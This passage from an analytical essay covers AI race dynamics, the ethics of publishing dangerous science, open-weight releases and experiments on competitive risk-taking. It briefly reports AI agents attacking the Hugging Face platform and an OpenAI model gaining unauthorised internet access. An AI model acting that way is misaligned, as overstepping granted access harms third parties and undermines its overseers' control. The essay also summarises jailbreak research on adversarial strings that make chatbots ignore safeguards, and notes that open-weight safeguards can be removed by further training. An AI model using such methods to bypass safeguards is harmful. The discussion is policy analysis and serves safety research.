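Countries can make the same mistake. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". But OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and he says in the same essay that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A Chinese reader could reasonably doubt that American companies have the risks under control. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks Americans to imagine that China is ahead, to show them how an American lead might look to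 China. It concludes that trying to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control and in the right hands.

A careful company's judgement may also change once it has a lead to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf argues that a company that is winning the race should not set its pace. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way.

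One of those proposals is for embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require them. Without that requirement, he expects AI companies to capture their evaluators. He argues that evaluators would either earn far less than the staff they assess, and so want jobs at the company, or depend on the industry's funders for similar salaries. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a 2001 accounting scandal.

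Karpf's objection counts more against trusting a leader than against having one. A careful company could stay in front while accepting limits it doesn't control. In November, Amodei called for laws that would let regulators halt the training of frontier models, which partly meets the objection. But 凤凰网 also reports that Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI sees a conflict between Amodei's public position and some of Anthropic's lobbying. The company promoted an earlier draft bill that would have narrowed the government's power to intervene in AI development.

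### How talk of a race can help create one

The premise that others will go ahead anyway is partly a prediction about how they will react. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that the language of a race could be dangerous in itself, because it may make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They suggest describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

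The break-even calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose the true chance that rivals would stop if the careful actor did is 70%. Pausing then carries a 4.5% risk, slightly less than the 5% risk of staying in front. But if constant talk of a race convinces the careful actor that the chance is only 50%, it will keep going, and its rivals may take this as proof that nobody intends to stop. In an assurance game, such expectations can cause the race that everyone fears.

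Some people who talk about a race also have a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a contest with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing AI safety regulation.

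This criticism doesn't show that the race is imaginary. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. Changing the language would help most where rivals would hold back if they trusted each other. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each rival does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back.

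### What a lead is worth

Amodei says that a Chinese lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about military dominance "more asserted than demonstrated". One country may have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more factories. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. Bauschard argues that an advantage matters militarily only if it works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release.

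He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that governments will keep control of it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability, large enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene before the advantage became decisive. But the sudden leap that would make winning most valuable is also the situation in which a state is most likely to lose control of the system.

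A careful leader wants a large lead so that it has time for safety work. But Katzke and Futerman think a rival that understands the stakes will tolerate the race only if it is close enough for the rival to believe it can win. If the rival falls far behind, it may attack data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes. Bauschard similarly warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

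Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its system might not get what it raced for. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign rivals would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. An American victory could then destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, especially if the government had developed the system quickly and in secret.

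These arguments are much weaker against a modest lead in ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish racing to superintelligence from pursuing a general technological advantage. For example, a country can try to keep up in cyber defence without seeking permanent dominance over its rivals.

### Evidence that would help decide

Amodei's theory predicts that rivals will copy costly safeguards even when no law or accident forces them to. Statements of support are weak evidence of this. On the day of his September essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed its general direction within nine hours, but none had to give anything up to do so. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy.

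Embedded evaluators are a better test. In September, Anthropic committed to having them, and by mid-November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI may have copied this good practice from Anthropic, but a White House accord had urged similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI might have made the change anyway.

The delay in training is a harder test, because it gives up time in the race itself. On the day Anthropic announced it, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI had also paused some of its work in September, but only after one of its models gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A rival delaying a model as a precaution,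 without such an incident, would be stronger evidence for the race to the top. If rivals instead used Anthropic's delay to catch up, that would be evidence against it.

Rivals are also more likely to copy a safeguard if it doesn't hurt their share price. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. Investors may have approved of the caution, or thought a six-week delay would cost the company little.

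Researchers could test Amodei's admission that leading accelerates the field by checking whether competitors bring forward their training or spend more on computing after Anthropic takes the lead, compared with periods when another company is ahead. To find out which company is the careful one, outside evaluators would need to apply the same tests at all of them and publish the results.

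## Open science and the release of results that cannot be recalled

A company can stay ahead only by keeping some of its knowledge to itself. Scientists traditionally publish what they learn, and many people think AI developers should too, because they expect open publication to protect the public better than any one careful company could. But whoever has a result can usually publish it without anyone else's agreement.

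Publication is a clear example of a unilateralist situation. If ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still give it to everyone by publishing a paper. A laboratory can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish, because readers will already have learned the result.

Scientists also have strong reasons not to wait. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists deciding whether to release a result are also racing each other. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that funders increasingly require scientists to share their data, and that universities seldom give scientists tenure for work they have withheld. A scientist who suppresses a dangerous result gets no credit for it, and a rival may publish it a month later.

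### The case for openness

Other scientists can check a result only if they have enough detail to repeat the work, so secrecy can leave mistakes uncorrected. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues, this also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins, so the secrecy had made the toxin seem more dangerous than it was.

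Openness can also speed up defence. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, the scientific advances of the Covid-19 pandemic came partly from the quick sharing of knowledge, which began when Chinese researchers released the coronavirus genome. Some people think the only way to find out which dangers are real is to let information flow freely, and that censorship merely drives worrying research underground.

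A third argument is about power, since people who keep a secret also decide how to use it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, considers the dangers of proprietary AI much greater than "any imagined catastrophe caused by the misuse of open source AI systems". Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI, though AI safety researchers disagreed about openness.

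Scientists who publish something dangerous often say that somebody else would soon have found it. If so, secrecy can only delay both the harm and the benefit, so this argument does not by itself favour publication. The case for publishing depends on whether attackers or defenders would make better use of the extra time.

### The case for restraint

Suppose attackers could exploit a discovery one year after it was published, defenders would need five years from learning of it to protect against it, and someone else would publish it in two years anyway. Publishing now leaves the public exposed for four years. Waiting two years without telling anyone only postpones those four years. But if the discoverer tells the defenders now and publishes in two years, the defenders get a two-year head start and the exposure falls to two years.

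Lewis, Millett and colleagues similarly recommend disclosing dangerous information in whatever way most disadvantages people who would misuse it. They think the right amount of secrecy depends on who those people are. A powerful state could probably rediscover an easy result, so publishing it gives the state little and may help defenders a lot. But an amateur might never find it without help, so publishing it can be risky even if any competent laboratory could.

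They add that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a serious danger does more harm than overestimating it. The botulinum case shows that overestimates also do harm, but other laboratories could correct that mistake once they had samples. If researchers publish dangerous results because they underestimated the danger, withdrawing the paper cannot correct the mistake.

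Restraint can backfire if it comes late. When people argue publicly about whether a paper should appear, attackers learn which work experts consider most dangerous. Warnings can have the same effect. Lewis, Millett and colleagues report that international condemnation of biological weapons helped convince Japan that the weapons were useful, and that American fears of bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

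### The physicists of 1939

In 1935, years before anyone discovered that uranium could be split, Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, expected most people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

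By mid-March, experiments at Columbia suggested that a chain reaction might just be possible. Szilard later recalled that he had little doubt "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. He and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued against publication. Fermi still disagreed, but said he would accept the majority's decision, and asked the journal to delay the group's papers. His approach resembled the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues proposed more than seventy years later.

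According to Weart, only one other team, led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris, was then doing similar experiments. Szilard had written to Joliot in February to warn that a cable about secrecy might follow, but weeks passed without one, and the French published their first result in March. At the end of that month, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled them a plan. Scientists would still send their papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately.

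The plan was clever because it let scientists keep the credit for a discovery without publishing it. Two leading British physicists and a rival American group agreed to support it. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that a bomb was practical or that physicists could keep the secret.

Joliot refused. His team thought nuclear power was much nearer than a bomb, and worried that they would lose funding if others published first. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little influence. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of German hands. Finally, an American news agency had wrongly reported that another team had already announced the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out and further restraint looked pointless. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,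 the American government's account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason why restraint looked pointless, which is that an American letter had appeared in print before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

The next French paper appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

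Joliot's decision fits both explanations of how one actor can endanger everyone. He thought the danger was more remote than Szilard did, and he also believed he was in a race to publish. His team thought that scientists everywhere were working on the problem and would publish if his team did not. In fact, the only other team close to the result had already agreed to delay publication.

Secrecy worked better a year later. In 1940, measurements by Fermi and a student showed that a common material would work very well in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their group eventually persuaded him. Competent German scientists made the same measurement later that year and got it wrong. They then relied on a much rarer material and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course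 of the war.

Even then, two physicists in California published an important clue because they had not seen its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on uranium before publication. The committee promised authors that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within a few weeks, it had kept sensitive American work on fission out of print. Physicists did this without the government, although Germany's conquest of France had made them much more willing to cooperate.

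Joseph Rotblat at first kept his idea about a chain reaction to himself, but he later worked on the American bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he says that fear of Germany was the only reason he took part. He left in late 1944, after concluding that the Germans would not succeed, and the museum describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. One physicist's silence might have delayed the bomb in 1939, but by 1944 thousands of other people could carry on the work, and the project finished it without him.

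### The hydrogen bomb article

In the late 1970s, people thought only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, decided to publish the mechanism. Bostrom and colleagues report that the magazine's staff thought nuclear secrecy let a small elite decide policy without public scrutiny. The staff accepted that the article might help other countries get the bomb, but judged that breaking the secrecy was worth that risk.

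In March 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the judge feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, and saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details. The article's author, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. Physicists at a government laboratory then wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen described the mechanism in a letter to a second senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

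The government's attempt to suppress the information made many more people willing to publish it. The decision had belonged to one magazine, but now any newspaper could make a point about press freedom by printing the information.

*Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, a letter to a newspaper, states that there is no evidence anyone built a bomb because of the article. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government that had learned from the article would be unlikely to admit it. We can also learn little from the case about secrets that aren't already scattered through published sources. But it does weaken the magazine's claim to special responsibility, since others could also have worked out what Morland pieced together.

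### The moratorium on genetic engineering

In 1974, a group of American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they worried that a harmless microbe might become dangerous. Any capable laboratory could have ignored the request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. Time's *DOOMSDAY* calls the moratorium the first such attempt at self-policing since 1939.

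The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, who led the group and helped organise the conference, writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that the participants decided research should continue under strict guidelines, although they had few data and some well-known scientists objected. Governments then issued such guidelines. Over the next thirty years, scientists carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with recombinant DNA, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from it.

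Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to hold back, but not that their restraint prevented a disaster. Berg himself says that those who thought the experiments posed no risk turned out to be right. The biologists could not have known this in 1974, and it was worth pausing for about seven months to check.

The biologists also asked for much less than Szilard had, only a temporary halt to some experiments and a conference to decide what came next. They announced their concerns in a leading journal and did not want anyone to keep a secret. If every laboratory stopped, none would lose its place in the race for credit. A laboratory that broke the moratorium could hardly have published the results without revealing the violation.

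Berg doubts that the same approach would settle later disputes. In 1974, the researchers themselves raised the alarm, even though this set back their own work, and they agreed on a plan before lasting opposition had formed. He thinks modern controversies more often involve economic self-interest and irreconcilable moral disagreements. Critics complained that Asilomar left out biological warfare and the ethics of changing human genes. Berg replies that the participants had to deal with the immediate danger first, and that the other issues were still far off.

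### Viruses and the journals

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations published the unexpected finding that a mousepox virus they had made killed even vaccinated mice. This raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. Two committees had reviewed the proposal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had mentioned that the virus might become lethal but thought this unlikely.

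The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar virus without realising the danger. Lewis, Millett and colleagues report that some experts thought the paper helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on smallpox drugs, while others thought it only increased the danger. They also mention stories of researchers who got alarming results and quietly threw away their viruses. If those stories are true, several people held back before one group published, as the theory of the curse would predict. Nobody knows how many did, because researchers who hold back in this way leave no record of it.

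The following year, scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had made live poliovirus artificially. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says specialists were not surprised, since related work had existed for more than twenty years. The announcement still changed the political debate, because it showed that someone could make a virus without a sample of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003) lists the poliovirus paper among those that increased concern about publication after the 2001 terrorist attacks. Until then, American policy had relied on classifying research that was too dangerous to publish.

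The Journal Editors and Authors Group responded in 2003 with its *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. The group agreed that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and that the author should then change the paper or the journal should reject it. The 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, as well as Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists who had made the poliovirus. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, though the same detail often makes a paper dangerous.

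Screening has almost never stopped a paper. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports these figures:

| Where reviewers looked | Submissions | Flagged for security concerns |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 statement | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–08 | 74,000 | 28, none rejected on these grounds |

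Perhaps very few papers are dangerous enough to reject. Rappert thinks the numbers also reflect how reviewers identify dangers and weigh them against benefits, and the rules never explained how to do this in practice. A reviewer can usually name a specific benefit, such as a vaccine, while the harm depends on what some unknown person might do. An author may also avoid sending a worrying paper to a journal that screens strictly.

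Many journals don't screen at all. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by the ethicist David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, only about 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on papers that people might misuse. An author rejected by one journal can try another or post the paper online, so a few careful journals cannot do much alone. The editors' statement mentions that scientists also share results at meetings and on the internet.

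The most serious test came in 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan had separately made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September, before any outside body had decided whether they should become public. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* consulted the US government's biosecurity advisers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December the advisers voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. They wanted the journals to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the experiments.

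*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that approved researchers were to receive the missing details. This would have given defenders the information first, but no suitable system existed. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under an American policy from 1985, fundamental research could be either published or classified. Classification was impractical because the scientists had already done the work in the open. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication once they had dealt with how to explain the work to the public. Both papers later appeared in full.

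In January 2012, about forty flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. Governments later began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. Stopping risky experiments beforehand is more promising than screening finished papers, because an experiment that is never done leaves no result to hide. Lewis, Millett and colleagues consider the argument over publication largely unresolved. Supporters say that health officials need to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for, while opponents say the scientists created a danger to study it.

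Researchers caused a similar dispute by making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. They published their work in 2018 after review. The virologist Volker Thiel agreed the concern was valid, but argued in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that the paper did not greatly change the likelihood of someone recreating smallpox.

Thiel may well be right, and specialists made much the same point about poliovirus in 2002. But if each paper adds only a little to what people already know, editors can approve every one while the total danger keeps rising. To prevent this, someone would have to judge a line of research as a whole, preferably before it starts.

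### How openness can tighten a race

A paper on a virus mainly affects who can misuse the virus, but publishing AI research also affects how carefully developers build the next system. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.

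Bostrom worries most that the leader could no longer pause without losing its lead. If a developer had a one-month lead but needed six months to build and test a way of controlling its finished system, taking that time would probably let a less careful rival overtake it. The same applies to safeguards that make a system slower or less capable. In Bostrom's example, a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, so only a developer with a large advantage could use it and stay ahead.

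Openness may also make losing less painful. If developers expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and openness shrinks the lead from 0.6 to 0.2. The chance of disaster then rises from 40% to 80%. If openness also halves enmity, the chance is 60%. To keep the danger from rising, enmity must fall by at least two thirds, the same proportion as the lead. Gan's result covers the extreme case, in which everyone publishes immediately, so no prize remains and there is no reason to hurry.

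Developers need to trust that their rivals will keep sharing. Bostrom considers a plan to stay open while AI is weak and become secretive when it gets dangerous. This might bring the early benefits of openness without making the final stage of the race more competitive. But if developers can stop sharing when they like, nobody can rely on their promise to share the most valuable systems.

Bostrom agrees that openness could prevent a small group from taking all the benefits of AI, but he gives reasons why it might not. If the last obstacle to advanced AI is a single clever idea, open research could let a tiny group add that idea to everyone else's work and win. If the obstacle is computing power, openness favours those who already have money and political influence. He also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, because developers who share code may also share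 its flaws.

Outsiders may still do more for safety than for capabilities. Developers soon find out if a system performs badly, but they can fool themselves for longer about whether it is safe, so an outside opinion is more useful to them on safety. Outside researchers may also care more about the public good than employees do. Bostrom therefore thinks developers should share safety methods, and he generally welcomes openness about their goals and how they govern themselves. He is less sure about revealing capabilities, which would help society prepare but could intensify a race. Developers can be open in all these ways without publishing their source code.

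### Open weights

OpenAI tried a compromise in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to produce spam and disinformation, so it released a small version and withheld the largest. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy of the largest version and would release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, because he thought releasing it would discourage companies from being cautious in future. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they trained using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

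By later standards, GPT-2 was harmless. OpenAI's caution delayed public access to a model of its kind by about six months, until someone else released an equivalent. Leahy changed his mind and followed the principle of conformity, but this could not extend the delay because others were still able to act. The graduates judged the matter differently and did not follow the principle.

Releasing a model's weights goes further than publishing research, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards through more training. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block a user or fix a fault, but no company can do this for copies on other people's computers. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model. In December Amazon released those of its Ergo model, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo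 targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories and were only some months behind the strongest closed models.

Researchers usually ask how much danger a release adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that existing studies of threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons were too weak to answer this. Many had not compared the models with other tools, such as search engines.

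OpenAI ran a more direct test before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biological tasks than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

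The test was sensible because it measured what a determined attacker could achieve rather than how the model behaved with its safeguards on. But it tested a 2025 model, and open models have since become much more capable. Comparing each release with earlier ones also creates the same problem as it did with the virus papers. The least cautious developer raises the level of danger that everyone else treats as normal, so each later release seems to add little risk.

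Developers may be able to make some models safer before releasing them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data for small models. The models then resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method would offer less protection against an attacker who already had the right documents.

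Open weights have also helped defenders find weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to develop strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards. The strings often worked on closed models from leading companies too. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, which gave defenders a short head start. But a hostile group could have used the same open models to find the weakness and told nobody. The study is good evidence that openness helps safety research, but not that it helps defenders more than attackers.

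When others are releasing comparable models, one developer's refusal may achieve little. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of releasing a model of a certain capability within a year. The chance that at least one will is 83%, and if one developer firmly refuses, it falls only to 76%. With just two developers, the same refusal lowers it from 51% to 30%. A refusal therefore matters most at the frontier, where few others have anything similar to release.

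If open models are six months behind the frontier, a leading developer could also spend those months letting trusted organisations use its model to find and fix weaknesses that attackers will soon be able to exploit. But if it simply keeps the model to itself, defenders will be no better prepared when someone else releases an equivalent.

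## Experiments on whether competition makes players take more risk

Joliot might have published even if he hadn't thought other teams were about to. We can't settle such questions from history, but experimenters can give people the same choice with and without rivals. They can also check whether people behave as the models of races assume.

### A race between pairs of people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the repeated race described earlier into a game for people recruited online. Each person ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won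 100 points, worth £2.

Playing Unsafe raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. In the 60% treatment, someone who played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The loser faced no risk and kept their smaller earnings.

The researchers' formulas give these average totals for players who make the same choice in every round.

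| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the race is an assurance game for these players. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if they are at least 68% sure that their rival will too, while at 90%, being 3% sure is enough.

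Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they played it 56% of the time in both treatments. The researchers also predicted that participants who were more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice between six gambles, would play Unsafe at a different rate from the rest, but this prediction also failed.

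After seeing the early results, the researchers added the 10% treatment, in which people played Unsafe 64% of the time, slightly but significantly more than in the other two treatments. However, they recruited this group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between treatments was no longer significant.

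### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people played Unsafe more often if their opponent had just done so. For people who had just played Safe themselves, the coefficient was 0.61, which means the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the coefficient was only 0.28 and fell just short of significance.

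The evidence about being ahead or behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not predicted any of these patterns, and they warn against treating them as causal.

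They also built a model of imitation like that of Han and colleagues. Its four strategies are Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. If players respond strongly to payoffs, Always Unsafe does best at 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying at 90%.

The result at 90% depends on the loser facing no risk of a setback. A player who starts Safe and then copies an opponent who is always Unsafe stays half a step behind for the whole race. They lose the prize but avoid that risk, so they average about 17 points, compared with 7 if they had played Unsafe throughout. Losing on purpose would not protect a player in a race where the winner's disaster also harmed the loser.

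This version of the model fits the participants' choices badly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculate that it predicts rates of Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han got much closer by assuming that players hardly respond to payoffs. In the version that fits best, a player has only a 55% chance of copying someone who earns 20 points more, compared with 50% if payoffs made no difference. With that much randomness, many sets of strategies could produce roughly even play, so the fit is weak evidence for these four strategies.

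### Playing with and without rivals

Everyone in the previous experiment had exactly one rival, so it can't show whether competition itself makes people take risks. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, varied the competition in a game where the best strategy was to take no risk. Each of 192 Norwegian students started every round with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. In most groups, a win paid four times the bet. The player with the most points then won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

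Betting lowers a player's chance of winning the prize, even though it looks like the way to get ahead. In a group of four, someone who bets less than everyone else wins whenever the other three all lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time. Yet many students bet heavily, especially when they had more rivals.

| Group | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 18 | 63% |
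| Four players | 37 | 28% |
| Four players, told the winner's total each round | 51 | 20% |

Eriksen and Kvaløy halved the prize for pairs, so average earnings were the same in groups of two and four. Their results are therefore good evidence that more rivals can lead people to take risks that don't pay. Students took more of these risks when they were told about the winner, and they bet more after a round with a high winning total. A very high total could only come from a winning bet, so the news probably made gambling look wiser than it was.

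In most models of races, cutting corners improves a player's own chances, but the Norwegian students took risks that hurt theirs. If developers make the same mistake, a race could be more dangerous than those models predict, though explaining the odds to developers might also help more.

People also gamble when they have no rivals. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, had people watch a number that moved up or down four times a second and tended to fall. They could stop it at any time, and whoever stopped at the higher value won. Players often let it run, as theory predicts for a contest. But they behaved similarly when they played alone for a reward that made it best to stop at once. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the contest was not the only cause of the gambling, and that some people seem to enjoy taking risks. Without such a comparison, researchers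 could easily attribute all the gambling to competition.

The rules of a contest also affect how much risk players take. In Spadoni and Potters (2018), *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, players were most likely to take extra risks when they had seven rivals instead of one and small differences in performance counted for more. This fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which players have more reason to cut corners when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found no sign that competing makes people more willing to take risks afterwards, and if anything it made them more cautious.

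### Falling behind

Other contests give more support to the idea that people who are behind take more risks. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risks when the researchers ranked them and when their pay depended on beating others. Among students, only the competitive pay had an effect. Embrey and colleagues point out that taking more risk raised the expected return in this experiment, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake. They also cite an experiment by Nieken and Sliwka in which players who started behind tended to choose the riskier option.

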